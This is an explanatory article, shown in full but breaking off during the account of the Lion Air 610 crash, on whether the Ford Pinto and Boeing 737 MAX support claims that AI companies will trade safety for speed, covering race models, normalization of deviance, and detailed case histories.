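# The Ford Pinto and the Boeing 737 MAX as analogies for AI companies trading safety for speed

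## What are the Ford Pinto and the 737 MAX meant to show about AI?

The Ford Pinto was a small American car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car struck it from behind. The Boeing 737 MAX is an airliner that crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence cite both as precedents. They argue that competition led Ford and Boeing to release unsafe products, and that the same pressure will act on the companies that build AI.

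The best-known version comes from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a survey for general readers ("the Overview"). By its account, Ford faced a rising share of imported cars through the 1960s. It planned a new model, the Pinto, in only 25 months and delivered it ahead of schedule, with the fuel tank near the rear bumper. People died when Pintos caught fire, and a jury held Ford liable. Boeing wanted to bring a more fuel-efficient aircraft, the 737 MAX, to market quickly to compete with Airbus. The hurry led to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), and inadequate testing and pilot training resulted in two crashes and 346 deaths. The Overview also cites the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands after a Union Carbide subsidiary had cut spending on maintenance and training.

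The Pinto and the 737 MAX are first meant to show that one can imagine similar pressures leading companies to release unsafe AI systems. The claim two paragraphs later is stronger. It holds that careful developers will be slower and may lose out, so even companies that want to take care will probably give in to the same pressures. A single disaster is enough to support the first claim, but the second is about what companies tend to do, so supporting it requires a mechanism and some idea of how often it operates.

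### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A company that releases before its rivals wins extra profit or market share, a first-mover gain.
2. Safety work takes time.
3. A company that does the work therefore loses ground to one that skips it.
4. Companies fear this and cut the work, so unsafe products reach the public.
5. AI companies face the same pressure, so they will release unsafe AI.

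The outcome is a safety race, in which each company cuts safety work because it fears a rival will ship first, and everyone ends up worse off than if all the companies had been careful.

A small example shows when this works. Two firms share a market worth 100. If they release at the same time, each gets 50. If one releases while the other is still testing, the first gets 80 and the second gets 20. Testing cuts the chance of a serious accident from 10% to 1%. An accident costs the firm responsible 100, so testing cuts a firm's expected loss from 10 to 1. The table gives one firm's expected earnings.

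| | Rival tests | Rival ships early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 49 | 19 |
| Firm ships early | 70 | 40 |

A firm does better by shipping early whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 70 rather than 49 if the rival tests, and 40 rather than 19 if the rival doesn't. Both firms therefore ship early and get 40 each, though they would each get 49 if both tested.

Different numbers can reverse the result. Shipping early earns a firm an extra 30 whatever its rival does, but raises the chance of an accident by nine percentage points. It is the better choice only if 0.09 times the firm's own loss from an accident is less than 30, so the loss must be below about 333. Above that figure, testing is better, even if the rival has already shipped. A smaller first-mover gain lowers this threshold. If early release produced a split of 55 to 45 instead of 80 to 20, the gain would be 5, and a loss of 56 would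 be enough to make testing worthwhile.

The firm's decision depends on its own loss, which may be much smaller than the harm. Say an accident does damage worth 1,000 and the firm pays 100 of it. The other 900 is an externality, a harm that falls on others. Courts could make skipping tests unprofitable by requiring the firm to pay a little over a third of the damage, or just over 333. A regulator could do the same by barring untested products. Hendrycks and colleagues favour regulation that holds every developer to a common standard, and they want it in place before a catastrophe. They also want developers to be legally liable for damage. But liability is limited by what a firm owns. A firm with total assets of 200 cannot pay 333, and no company could pay for accidents on the scale that the Overview discusses.

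The example also assumes that testing does nothing for sales. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, disputes this for AI, arguing that the pressure to release new models has itself given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools, the methods that make a model behave as people intend. Where he is right, safety work is part of the product, and companies lose less by doing it. Hendrycks and colleagues had noticed some of this overlap in training a model on users' preferences, which makes it both less toxic and more capable. But this applies to faults that users notice. The market gives companies much less reason to prevent a rare accident that no customer can foresee when buying.

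*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a formal model of such a race ten years before the Overview. The model has *n* teams, each with a capability *c* drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team picks a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team is indifferent to who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

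If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), or total safety if that fraction is 1 or more. When µ and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity, *e*, reduces the risk with two teams to zero. If enmity stays at 1 but each of the two teams learns its own capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. The researchers were surprised that more information increased the risk.

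In this model, the winning team loses everything it hoped to gain if there is a disaster, so teams would race even if no harm fell on outsiders. They cut precautions because they fear a rival will win, and higher damages would not obviously stop them. Armstrong and colleagues look instead to joint projects and greater trust between teams. They also assume that finishing first brings a very large advantage, which does not describe the market for small cars or airliners well.

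### Calculation or drift

The example of Ford and Boeing assumes that a company knows the risks and calculates whether to accept them. Researchers who study corporate disasters call this amoral calculation, meaning that managers knowingly weigh the cost of safety against the cost of harm and choose the harm. The Pinto is a standard example. *Homo economicus to model human behavior is ethically doubtful and mathematically inconsistent* (2022) describes Ford comparing the $137 million cost of better fuel tanks with a benefit of $49.5 million and keeping the old design. Ford's managers may not have based their decision on those figures.

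The sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed a different explanation, normalization of deviance, in her study of Challenger, the US space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. Engineers had seen the rubber seals in the booster rockets erode on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe. The managers who approved Challenger's final launch believed it would be safe.

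Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, put the 737 MAX beside Challenger and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Their thesis is that all three organizations drifted into disaster without anyone choosing it, and that AI developers are open to the same drift. They name four conditions that feed it:

- pressure to produce;
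- false comfort from past success;
- a division of labour that keeps warnings from the people who decide;
- overseers who have grown too close to the companies they oversee.

Boeing is their main example of the last. Its own employees did much of the safety analysis that was nominally the responsibility of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft designs.

Barkett and colleagues still give competition a role. They trace the 737 MAX to Airbus's announcement of a new version of its A320, after which Boeing chose to modify an old aircraft instead of designing a new one. But they leave out the manager who weighs lives against money and accepts the deaths. They are not entirely consistent. In arguing for outside oversight, they write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode their concerns under commercial pressure, which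 is closer to calculation than to drift.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. In the example of the two firms, years without an accident might persuade managers that an untested product carries a 2% risk when the true figure is still 10%. They would then believe that testing lowers the risk by one percentage point instead of nine, and the loss needed to make them test would rise from about 333 to 3,000. A fine large enough to deter a company that knowingly weighs the risk may therefore not deter one that has come to underestimate it. For this reason, Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules and penalties will be enough by themselves. They also ask for safety staff who can halt a release and do not answer to the managers under pressure to ship, and for evaluators whose access and funding do not depend on the developer.

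Other writers who apply Boeing to AI combine the two explanations. *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, blames the crashes on Boeing putting profit ahead of safety, but adds that executives are not evil and that shortcuts meant for one occasion become habits. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists the 737 MAX as an example of bad incentives. It says business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety activities, and that the company argued to regulators that the software's performance on a military tanker was enough evidence. But it also says accidents can happen even when every part works as designed and everyone acts in good faith. The paper applies the lesson of Boeing to systems already in use, and rejects the focus on risk from hypothetical future AI found in much of the Overview.

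Another argument from the Boeing case concerns the software more than the company. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it. Some see MCAS as a crude example of the opposite, because the software pushed the nose down again after pilots pulled it up. Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, discusses MCAS alongside Tesla's Autopilot and describes a failure to settle whether the human or the machine has final authority. She acknowledges that MCAS followed fixed rules and learned nothing. This argument doesn't depend on Boeing having a rival, so it doesn't support the claim about competition.

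The 737 MAX seems to be a more common example than the Pinto in recent AI writing, mostly as a story about companies and their regulators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI developers, cites the congressional investigation of the 737 MAX and the federal criminal case against Boeing. The Pinto is harder to find outside the Overview. Many people make the argument without either case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that when one company reduces safety testing to deploy sooner, others come under pressure to match it. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge used the Hindenburg airship disaster instead, in The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026).

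### From two disasters to a general rule

Ford and Boeing are in the argument because their products killed people. Cases chosen for their bad endings can show how hurrying leads to disaster, but not how often, as Barkett and colleagues concede about their own three cases. Finding out how often would require looking at companies that hurried and had no disaster. Ford's and Boeing's competitors would be an obvious place to start, since they were in the same races.

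In the Overview, Hendrycks and colleagues also list Challenger, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory as catastrophes that happened with little competitive pressure. Even by their own account, then, competition is not necessary for disaster. But Kroll and colleagues write that Soviet leaders had demanded faster construction of nuclear plants, and that on the night of the Chernobyl accident a safety test started many hours late so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas. If that is right, a state can produce the same hurry as a market, which complicates the Overview's suggestion that governments may eventually have to take direct control of general-purpose AI.

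Studies that compare many competitors, whatever became of them, are better evidence for a general rule. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, examined structural biologists, who compete to be first to publish the shape of a protein. A public databank scores each structure for quality, and the authors used what was known about a protein beforehand to predict how many citations it would bring. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th:

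- The promising proteins were 60% more likely to be the object of a race.
- Scientists finished them more than two months sooner.
- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

To check whether promising proteins are simply harder to solve, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that care less about publishing first, and found a weaker link between promise and poor quality. They also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition scientists believed they faced. Those who expected more competition planned to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

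This is good evidence that racing lowers quality, at least where speed brings credit and checking takes time. It is weaker evidence that racing lowers safety. A poor protein structure hurts nobody directly, and other laboratories usually redo it later for about $120,000 per structure, whereas the deaths in an air crash can't be undone.

Evidence on safety itself is more mixed. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was one standard deviation higher (7.6 percentage points), its expected accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. The pattern held when she compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it does not just reflect some airlines being better managed than others. It was strongest among smaller carriers, and the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests the FAA may have controlled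 the largest more tightly.

But Rose measured profit, which can be low for reasons other than competition. The closest test of competition in her data is the 1978 economic deregulation of US airlines, which freed carriers to compete while the FAA's safety rules stayed in force. Accident risk did not rise afterwards.

A later study complicates the link between profit and safety. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past, and less safe when they were close to their financial targets. Madsen doubted that managers were consciously cutting safety spending to reach those targets, which fits gradual drift better than deliberate calculation.

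Airlines also show that competition doesn't always make products dangerous. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) puts a passenger's risk of dying aboard a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million, and attributes this partly to shared information. Anyone working in aviation can report a hazard anonymously and without punishment, and safety scientists search the pooled reports for signs of trouble before an accident. Rival airlines can evidently operate very safely under a strong regulator with a common reporting system. But the system took decades to build, often in response to crashes, and the same industry later produced the 737 MAX.

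## What happened with the Ford Pinto, and was competition to blame?

Ford built the Pinto to compete with imported small cars. Imports grew from 6.1% of the US market in 1964 to 15.2% in 1971, according to the car-history site Indie Auto (2024). Ford's president, Semon Knudsen, was content to leave small cars to others because Ford made good money on larger ones. Lee Iacocca, the executive behind the Mustang, argued that Volkswagen and the Japanese would take the whole small-car market unless Ford built a rival to the Beetle, and he won. This account of the quarrel comes from *Pinto Madness* (1977), Mark Dowie's exposé in the magazine Mother Jones, which shaped most later versions of the case.

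Iacocca wanted the car to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds, cost no more than $2,000, and be in showrooms for the 1971 model year. Dowie put the schedule at just under 25 months, compared with the usual 43, but the figure depends on which date counts as the start. John Danley, in a 2005 article on the ethics of the case, dated the first planning to 1967, more than three years before the car went on sale in September 1970.

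Making the machines that stamp and press a car's parts takes about 18 months, and a carmaker normally finishes most of the design first. The Pinto's 25-month schedule would have left only seven months for design, so Ford made the machines while its engineers were still developing the car. By the time crash tests exposed a weakness, changing the body would have meant changing the machines, which Dowie valued at $200 million.

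The court record gives more detail on the design, mainly in the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). As is normal on appeal, the judges resolved every conflict in the evidence in favour of the plaintiffs, who had won at trial. The opinion therefore shows what a jury could reasonably believe and is not a neutral history.

On that reading, Ford put styling ahead of engineering because it was rushing. The shape the stylists chose required a fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space for the car to crumple before something hit the tank. Every other American car had far more. The Pinto's bumper was little more than a chrome strip, and its rear lacked the steel members that stiffened Ford's overseas models.

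A rear-end collision could push a Pinto's fuel tank forward into the differential housing, the casing around the gears in the middle of the rear axle. Exposed bolt heads on the casing could then puncture the tank. If the welds around the rear wheels also gave way, petrol could spray into the cabin. The plaintiffs' expert thought this happened to Lilly Gray in May 1972, when her Pinto stalled on a California freeway and a Ford Galaxie hit it at 28 to 37 mph. Gray died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body.

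### Crash tests and cheap repairs

Ford crash-tested prototypes and two production Pintos, partly to see whether the car would meet a rule proposed by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets car safety standards and can order recalls. A moving-barrier test rolls a barrier into a stationary car, while the much harsher fixed-barrier test sends the car backwards into a wall. The sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann, who re-examined the case in 1999, wrote that engineers considered a fixed-barrier test at 21.5 mph roughly equal to being hit by another car at 35 mph.

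The Pinto leaked fuel in both crash tests at 21 mph. In one, a moving barrier hit prototypes, pushing their tanks forward and puncturing them. In the other, a production car hit a fixed barrier, its filler pipe came off, and a bolt head punctured the tank.

Modified cars did better. Rubber bladders inside the tank stopped leaks at 21 mph, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31 mph, both against a fixed barrier. The California Court of Appeal also listed what each change would have cost. One package came to $15.30 a car:

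| Change | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Steel side members and cross members | $4.20 |
| Smooth differential housing | $2.10 |
| Stronger bumper | $2.60 |
| Eight more inches of crush space | $6.40 |
| Total | $15.30 |

With these changes, the tank would have been safe when a car the size of a Galaxie hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 mph, so it would probably have held in Gray's crash. Adding a bladder or a shield would have made the tank safe at 40 to 45 mph.

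Ford could have afforded this within its own price limit. A Time report from the period listed a basic Pinto at $1,944 and a basic Volkswagen at $1,899. Passing on the full $15.30 would have raised the Pinto's price to about $1,959. But it would also have widened the gap with Volkswagen from $45 to $60, and a Ford engineer told Dowie that adding even $25 to production costs could price a small car out of the market.

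Lee and Ermann report that some engineers also expected problems with the bladders outside the laboratory. Harold MacDonald, whose father had died in a fuel-tank fire, was the vice president who oversaw the car's engineering. He thought a tank above the axle was more dangerous because it was closer to the passengers.

### The memo and Exhibit 125

The cost-benefit comparison that made the Pinto a standard example of amoral calculation comes from a 1973 memo by two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby. Mother Jones (1977) printed their figures:

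| Item | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

The memo's arithmetic is right, but the result depends on doubtful inputs. The memo assumed one injury for every death, while a burn specialist quoted by Dowie put the true ratio at ten to one. With 1,800 injuries, the benefits would be about $158 million, more than the cost. With the memo's own injury count, the benefits would match the cost if each life were valued at about $689,000.

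But Ford prepared this calculation for NHTSA nearly three years after the Pinto went on sale, to argue against a proposed rule, not to choose the car's fuel tank. The memo concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It covered a year's sales of cars and light trucks by every manufacturer, not just the Pinto, which Ford was making at a rate of about half a million a year. The $200,000 was NHTSA's estimate of what a death costs society, rounded down from $200,725, not what Ford expected to pay in court.

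Dowie reported that Ford had sent the memo to regulators. But he also wrote that Ford waited eight years to improve the car because an internal cost-benefit analysis showed that earlier changes would not be profitable, and most people remember that version.

Another Ford document, Exhibit 125 at the trial, fits the analogy better. It was a report for a management meeting that MacDonald chaired in April 1971, seven months after the Pinto's launch. It recommended that Ford delay fitting bladders or protective "flak suits" around the tanks of all its cars, including the Pinto, from 1974 to 1976. The parts would cost $4 to $8 a car, and the delay would save $20.9 million. The California Court of Appeal held that a jury could reasonably infer that managers knew of a cheap remedy and put it off to increase profits.

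Exhibit 125 concerns Ford's own cars and money, so it is much closer to amoral calculation than the 1973 memo. It is weaker evidence of a safety race, because delaying the spending saved money but did not bring a car to market sooner. The Ford staff who wrote it were also planning for a federal standard that was not yet final, and they may have been thinking more about when it would take effect than about how many people would be burned.

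### Did Ford knowingly sell an unsafe car?

Harley Copp, a former executive in charge of Ford's crash tests, testified that the highest level of management knew the Pinto's tank could rupture at low speeds and that repairs were cheap, but approved the car anyway to save money. Other evidence supported part of his account. Copp's successor admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command, and Ford engineers had asked for two of the tests to show why the tank should be moved.

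Copp had left Ford in 1976. He said the company had forced him out for speaking up about safety, while Ford cited his absences and poor work. He also told the law professor Gary Schwartz that he had been a major source for Dowie's article, so his testimony and the article shouldn't count as two independent accounts.

Lee and Ermann found no single decision to sell a car that managers believed was unsafe. Engineers were still working out how to conduct rear-impact tests. According to a report from November 1970, after the launch, the purpose of one Pinto test was to develop a test procedure. Some engineers considered the results inconclusive, and the industry took it for granted that small cars would protect people less well in a crash.

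Dennis Gioia, who became Ford's recall coordinator in 1973, described something similar. He received a few reports of Pintos burning after slow collisions. Ford's procedures required either frequent failures or a clear link to a design defect before a recall, and his group voted unanimously against one. Its members had not seen the crash tests. When Gioia learned of the tests, he called a second meeting, but his colleagues still saw no defect. The Pinto met Ford's internal standard, and they thought any small, light car would crumple the same way.

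That is close to normalization of deviance, and it explains the recall office well. It is less convincing for the executives who approved the car because, according to evidence at trial, they had the test results. But they could have known that a tank leaked at 21 mph without believing the car was unusually dangerous. In 1970 there was no federal standard for rear impacts, and many of Ford's rivals also put the tank behind the axle.

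### How dangerous was the Pinto?

Dowie estimated that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people, and perhaps as many as 900, who would otherwise have escaped serious injury. NHTSA counted 27 deaths in rear-impact crashes with fire between 1970 and mid-1977, but did not establish how many of those people would have survived without the fire.

Schwartz compared the Pinto with other cars in his 1991 article *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. In 1975 and 1976, Pintos were 1.9% of cars on the road and were in 1.9% of fatal accidents involving fire. Counting deaths of every kind, the Pinto did about as well as the Chevrolet Vega and the AMC Gremlin, its main American rivals, and better than the Volkswagen Beetle. But it was somewhat worse than the average small car in fatal fires after rear impacts.

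That exception matters because it concerns the actual defect. By Schwartz's figures, only about 15% of fatal fire crashes were rear-end collisions, so a serious weakness there would barely raise the total. If a car had an average record in other fires but twice the average number of fatal rear-impact fires, its share of all fatal fire accidents would rise only from 1.9% to about 2.2%. Schwartz's comparison is good evidence against calling the Pinto a "firetrap", as Dowie did, but it doesn't show that the tank was safe. Schwartz thought the jury was right to hold Ford liable.

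### The recall and the trials

In 1974, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked NHTSA to recall the Pinto, but the agency found too little evidence to investigate. It opened an investigation in August 1977, the day after Dowie and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader held a press conference about the car. In May 1978, NHTSA told Ford that the fuel system was defective. Ford disagreed, but in June it recalled 1.5 million Pintos and Mercury Bobcats, a near-identical model. Mechanics fitted a longer filler pipe, a better seal, and a plastic shield between the tank and the parts that could puncture it.

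NHTSA had tested the Pinto unusually harshly. Its engineers replaced the standard barrier with a large car whose weighted nose slid under the Pinto and struck the tank. They also filled the tank with petrol and left the other car's headlights on as a possible ignition source. An NHTSA engineer later accepted that most small cars of the time would have failed the test, but compared this defence to a shoplifter's excuse that friends had got away with it.

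The Grimshaw jury had already awarded Grimshaw and Gray's family about $3.1 million in compensation, plus $125 million in punitive damages, in February 1978. The trial judge ordered a new trial unless Grimshaw accepted a cut in the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the result. Ford made roughly 2.4 million Pintos from 1971 to 1976, so fitting the $15.30 package to all of them would have cost about $36 million. The jury's original award was more than three times that amount, but the reduced total was less than a fifth of it. Ford also faced about 117 lawsuits over rear-end Pinto crashes, so this award was only part of its legal costs.

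In August 1978, two months after the recall, three teenage girls died in Indiana when a van hit their 1973 Pinto. Ford did not send the family a recall notice until 1979. A grand jury charged the company with reckless homicide. At trial, Ford's lawyers showed films of other small cars similarly damaged when hit by vans, and in 1980 the jury acquitted the company. The acquittal doesn't contradict the Grimshaw verdict, since a criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a civil award.

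### Is the Overview's account accurate?

Hendrycks and colleagues, citing Klier's *From tail fins to hybrids*, say that imports rose steadily throughout the 1960s. The figures for 1964 and 1971 confirm a large rise, but they don't show that it was steady or that it began in 1960. Klier describes a much longer decline in the market share of Detroit's three big carmakers, which fell by more than 40 percentage points between the mid-1950s and 2008.

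The Pinto does not seem to have arrived ahead of schedule. Mother Jones gives August 1970 as both the planned and the actual start of production. The schedule was much shorter than the industry norm, which may be why the car is mistakenly said to have arrived early.

The Overview also says, after referring to numerous fatalities, that a jury found Ford liable for "these deaths and injuries", but the case it cites concerned one death and one injury. Other juries also ruled against Ford, and the company settled many claims, but no jury held it liable for all the deaths in Pinto fires.

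The remark "Safety doesn't sell" is the least well-supported part of the account. Dowie attributed it to Iacocca in 1977 without giving a date or an occasion. The Overview cites a 1990 New York Times article and states that Ford's president said it "at the time". Iacocca later became president, but the California Court of Appeal describes him as an executive vice president when he conceived the Pinto.

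### Speed, cost, custom and regulation

None of these errors undermines the Overview's main claim, that competition contributed to the Pinto's faults. Iacocca wanted a small, cheap car quickly because imports were taking customers. He also had reason to hurry because the Gremlin came out about six months before the Pinto, and the Vega one day before. On a normal 43-month schedule, the Pinto would have arrived around March 1972, and Ford would have missed the 1971 model year, when it sold about 350,000 Pintos.

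But speed only helps explain the lack of crush space, which was hard to change once Ford had started making the tools, and not the missing shield. According to Mother Jones, a one-dollar plastic baffle had protected the tank in a test before the launch. A shield was also the only substantial change a NHTSA engineer saw at the rear of the 1977 Pinto that passed the federal test. Ford could have added a shield without redesigning the body, yet it sold the car for six model years without one. Cost better explains that delay, and probably deserves the largest share of the blame.

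American carmakers usually put a small car's fuel tank behind the axle, so Ford might have done the same even with another 18 months to develop the car. European and Japanese companies preferred to put it above the axle. Leslie Ball, a retired NASA safety chief, told Dowie he could name more than 40 European and Japanese models of similar price and weight with safer tank positions. Foreign competition didn't force Ford to choose its design, since many of the competing cars had a better one.

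Unsettled federal standards also played a part. NHTSA proposed a 20 mph moving-barrier test in January 1969, then switched to a harsher fixed-barrier test in August 1970, just as production began. In October 1971, Ford decided to leave its current Pintos unchanged until NHTSA clarified its position. The final standard, which returned to a moving barrier, applied only from the 1977 models. Ford was the only manufacturer to adopt the 1969 proposal voluntarily, which it did for its 1973 cars. But it had lobbied for years to delay the federal rule, so it was partly responsible for the uncertainty. Its prototypes had also failed a 21 mph test with a moving barrier, the milder of the two types.

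In the example of the two firms, safety work takes time, but at Ford it mostly added a few dollars to the cost of each car. The Pinto is therefore better evidence that price competition can lead a company to leave out cheap safety parts than that racing to release first makes products unsafe.

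## What happened with the 737 MAX, and was competition to blame?

Boeing did not originally plan to build the 737 MAX. In December 2010 its European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told staff that he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737. He expected Boeing to design a new small aircraft that might appear towards the end of the decade.

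American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, but in spring 2011 its chief executive reportedly telephoned Boeing's chief executive to warn that he was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In response, Boeing dropped its plan for a new aircraft design and offered a 737 with new engines. In July, American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, half of them A320neos, and promised to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them with the new engines. By the end of August, Boeing had commitments from five airlines for 496 of the re-engined 737s.

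Much of this history comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's judgements are harsh, but many of its facts come from Boeing's own emails and from interviews with the managers in charge.

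Putting new engines on the 737 was cheaper as well as quicker than developing a new aircraft. One industry analyst estimated in 2011 that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion to develop and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. Airlines would save too, because pilots who flew the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course if the FAA agreed that the two aircraft were similar enough. Otherwise, every pilot would need time in a flight simulator, and airlines had few for the MAX.

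Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective. In a December 2011 contract, it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per MAX if the FAA required such training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and $391 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing's profit on each MAX at $12 million to $15 million, so the rebate would have taken about 7% or 8% of that profit.

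### Why the aircraft needed MCAS

The 737 sits close to the ground, and the MAX's engines were too large to fit where the old ones had been, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. In that position, the engine casings produce some lift when the nose is high, which pushes the nose up further. A pilot pulling back on the controls would have felt them get lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, the point at which the wings stop producing enough lift. US certification rules instead require that the pilot has to keep pulling, so that nobody drifts into a stall without noticing.

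Boeing used MCAS to meet that rule. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high, the software tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

The first version of MCAS, the software that automatically pushed the MAX's nose down, activated only in steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never fly. It needed two signals, a high angle of attack and a high g-force, and could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. Test flights then revealed a similar handling weakness at low speed, and in March 2016 the MAX's general manager and its chief project engineer approved a stronger version to correct it. The stabilizer has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the g-force condition, because a slow approach to a stall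 produces no high g-force. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA still listed the limit as 0.6 degrees.

After these changes, one faulty sensor could start a dangerous cycle:

1. The sensor wrongly indicates that the nose is far too high.
2. MCAS moves the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds, and the nose drops.
3. The pilot stops the movement with a switch on the control column and brings the nose back up.
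4. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, MCAS begins again.

The stabilizer could move a little less than 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two MCAS activations in a row could take it from neutral to its limit. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The FAA's review of the aircraft lists the single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

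Boeing assumed pilots would break the cycle by treating a false MCAS activation like any other runaway stabilizer, a known emergency, and cutting the stabilizer's electric power with two switches. FAA guidance allows pilots four seconds to react, but in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after it strengthened MCAS in 2016.

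### What Boeing kept from pilots and the FAA

At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, hours after managers approved the stronger version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the stronger version. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

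Some of the people who should have alerted the FAA worked for Boeing. Under delegated certification, the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees check parts of a design on its behalf. This is practical because those engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to replace them. But they depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of those who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

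The committee's report describes several warnings inside the company:

| Year | Warning | Boeing's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to MCAS | Recorded it in at least six internal documents, but apparently never told the FAA |
| 2013 | An engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading as a check on the sensors | Rejected it because of cost and the risk of simulator training |
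| 2015 | An employee with FAA duties asked whether one failed sensor could set off MCAS | Kept the single sensor |
| 2016 | An engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue | A colleague thought it was not |
| 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | Planned to fix it in 2020 and did not tell airlines until after the first crash |

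At least four employees with FAA duties knew about the 2012 test, and the committee found no sign that any of them reported it. Boeing replied that it had no obligation to share the documents. An internal FAA review in February 2019 found no breach of regulations in how Boeing had certified MCAS, although it noted some of the assumptions about how pilots would react.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, reached similar conclusions about oversight in October 2019. It found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). It also blamed the FAA for assigning too few specialists to the new design (Insurance Journal, 2019). A better-staffed agency might have asked about the sensor without waiting for Boeing to mention it.

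Boeing's employees were certainly calculating when they played down MCAS to avoid the cost of training, but it is much less clear that anyone weighed that cost against lives. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the stronger version, he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had failed to counter it. If that is true, he accepted a risk he did not understand, which is closer to normalization of deviance than to amoral calculation.

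### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, pilots flying a Lion Air MAX to Jakarta found the nose repeatedly dropping. A mechanic had just fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor, which was giving false readings. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to use the two cutoff switches, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention that the crew had used the switches.

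The aircraft took off again the next morning as Lion Air flight 610, with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. They included the design of MCAS and its absence from the manual, but also the badly calibrated sensor, the incomplete log and the crew's handling of the emergency.

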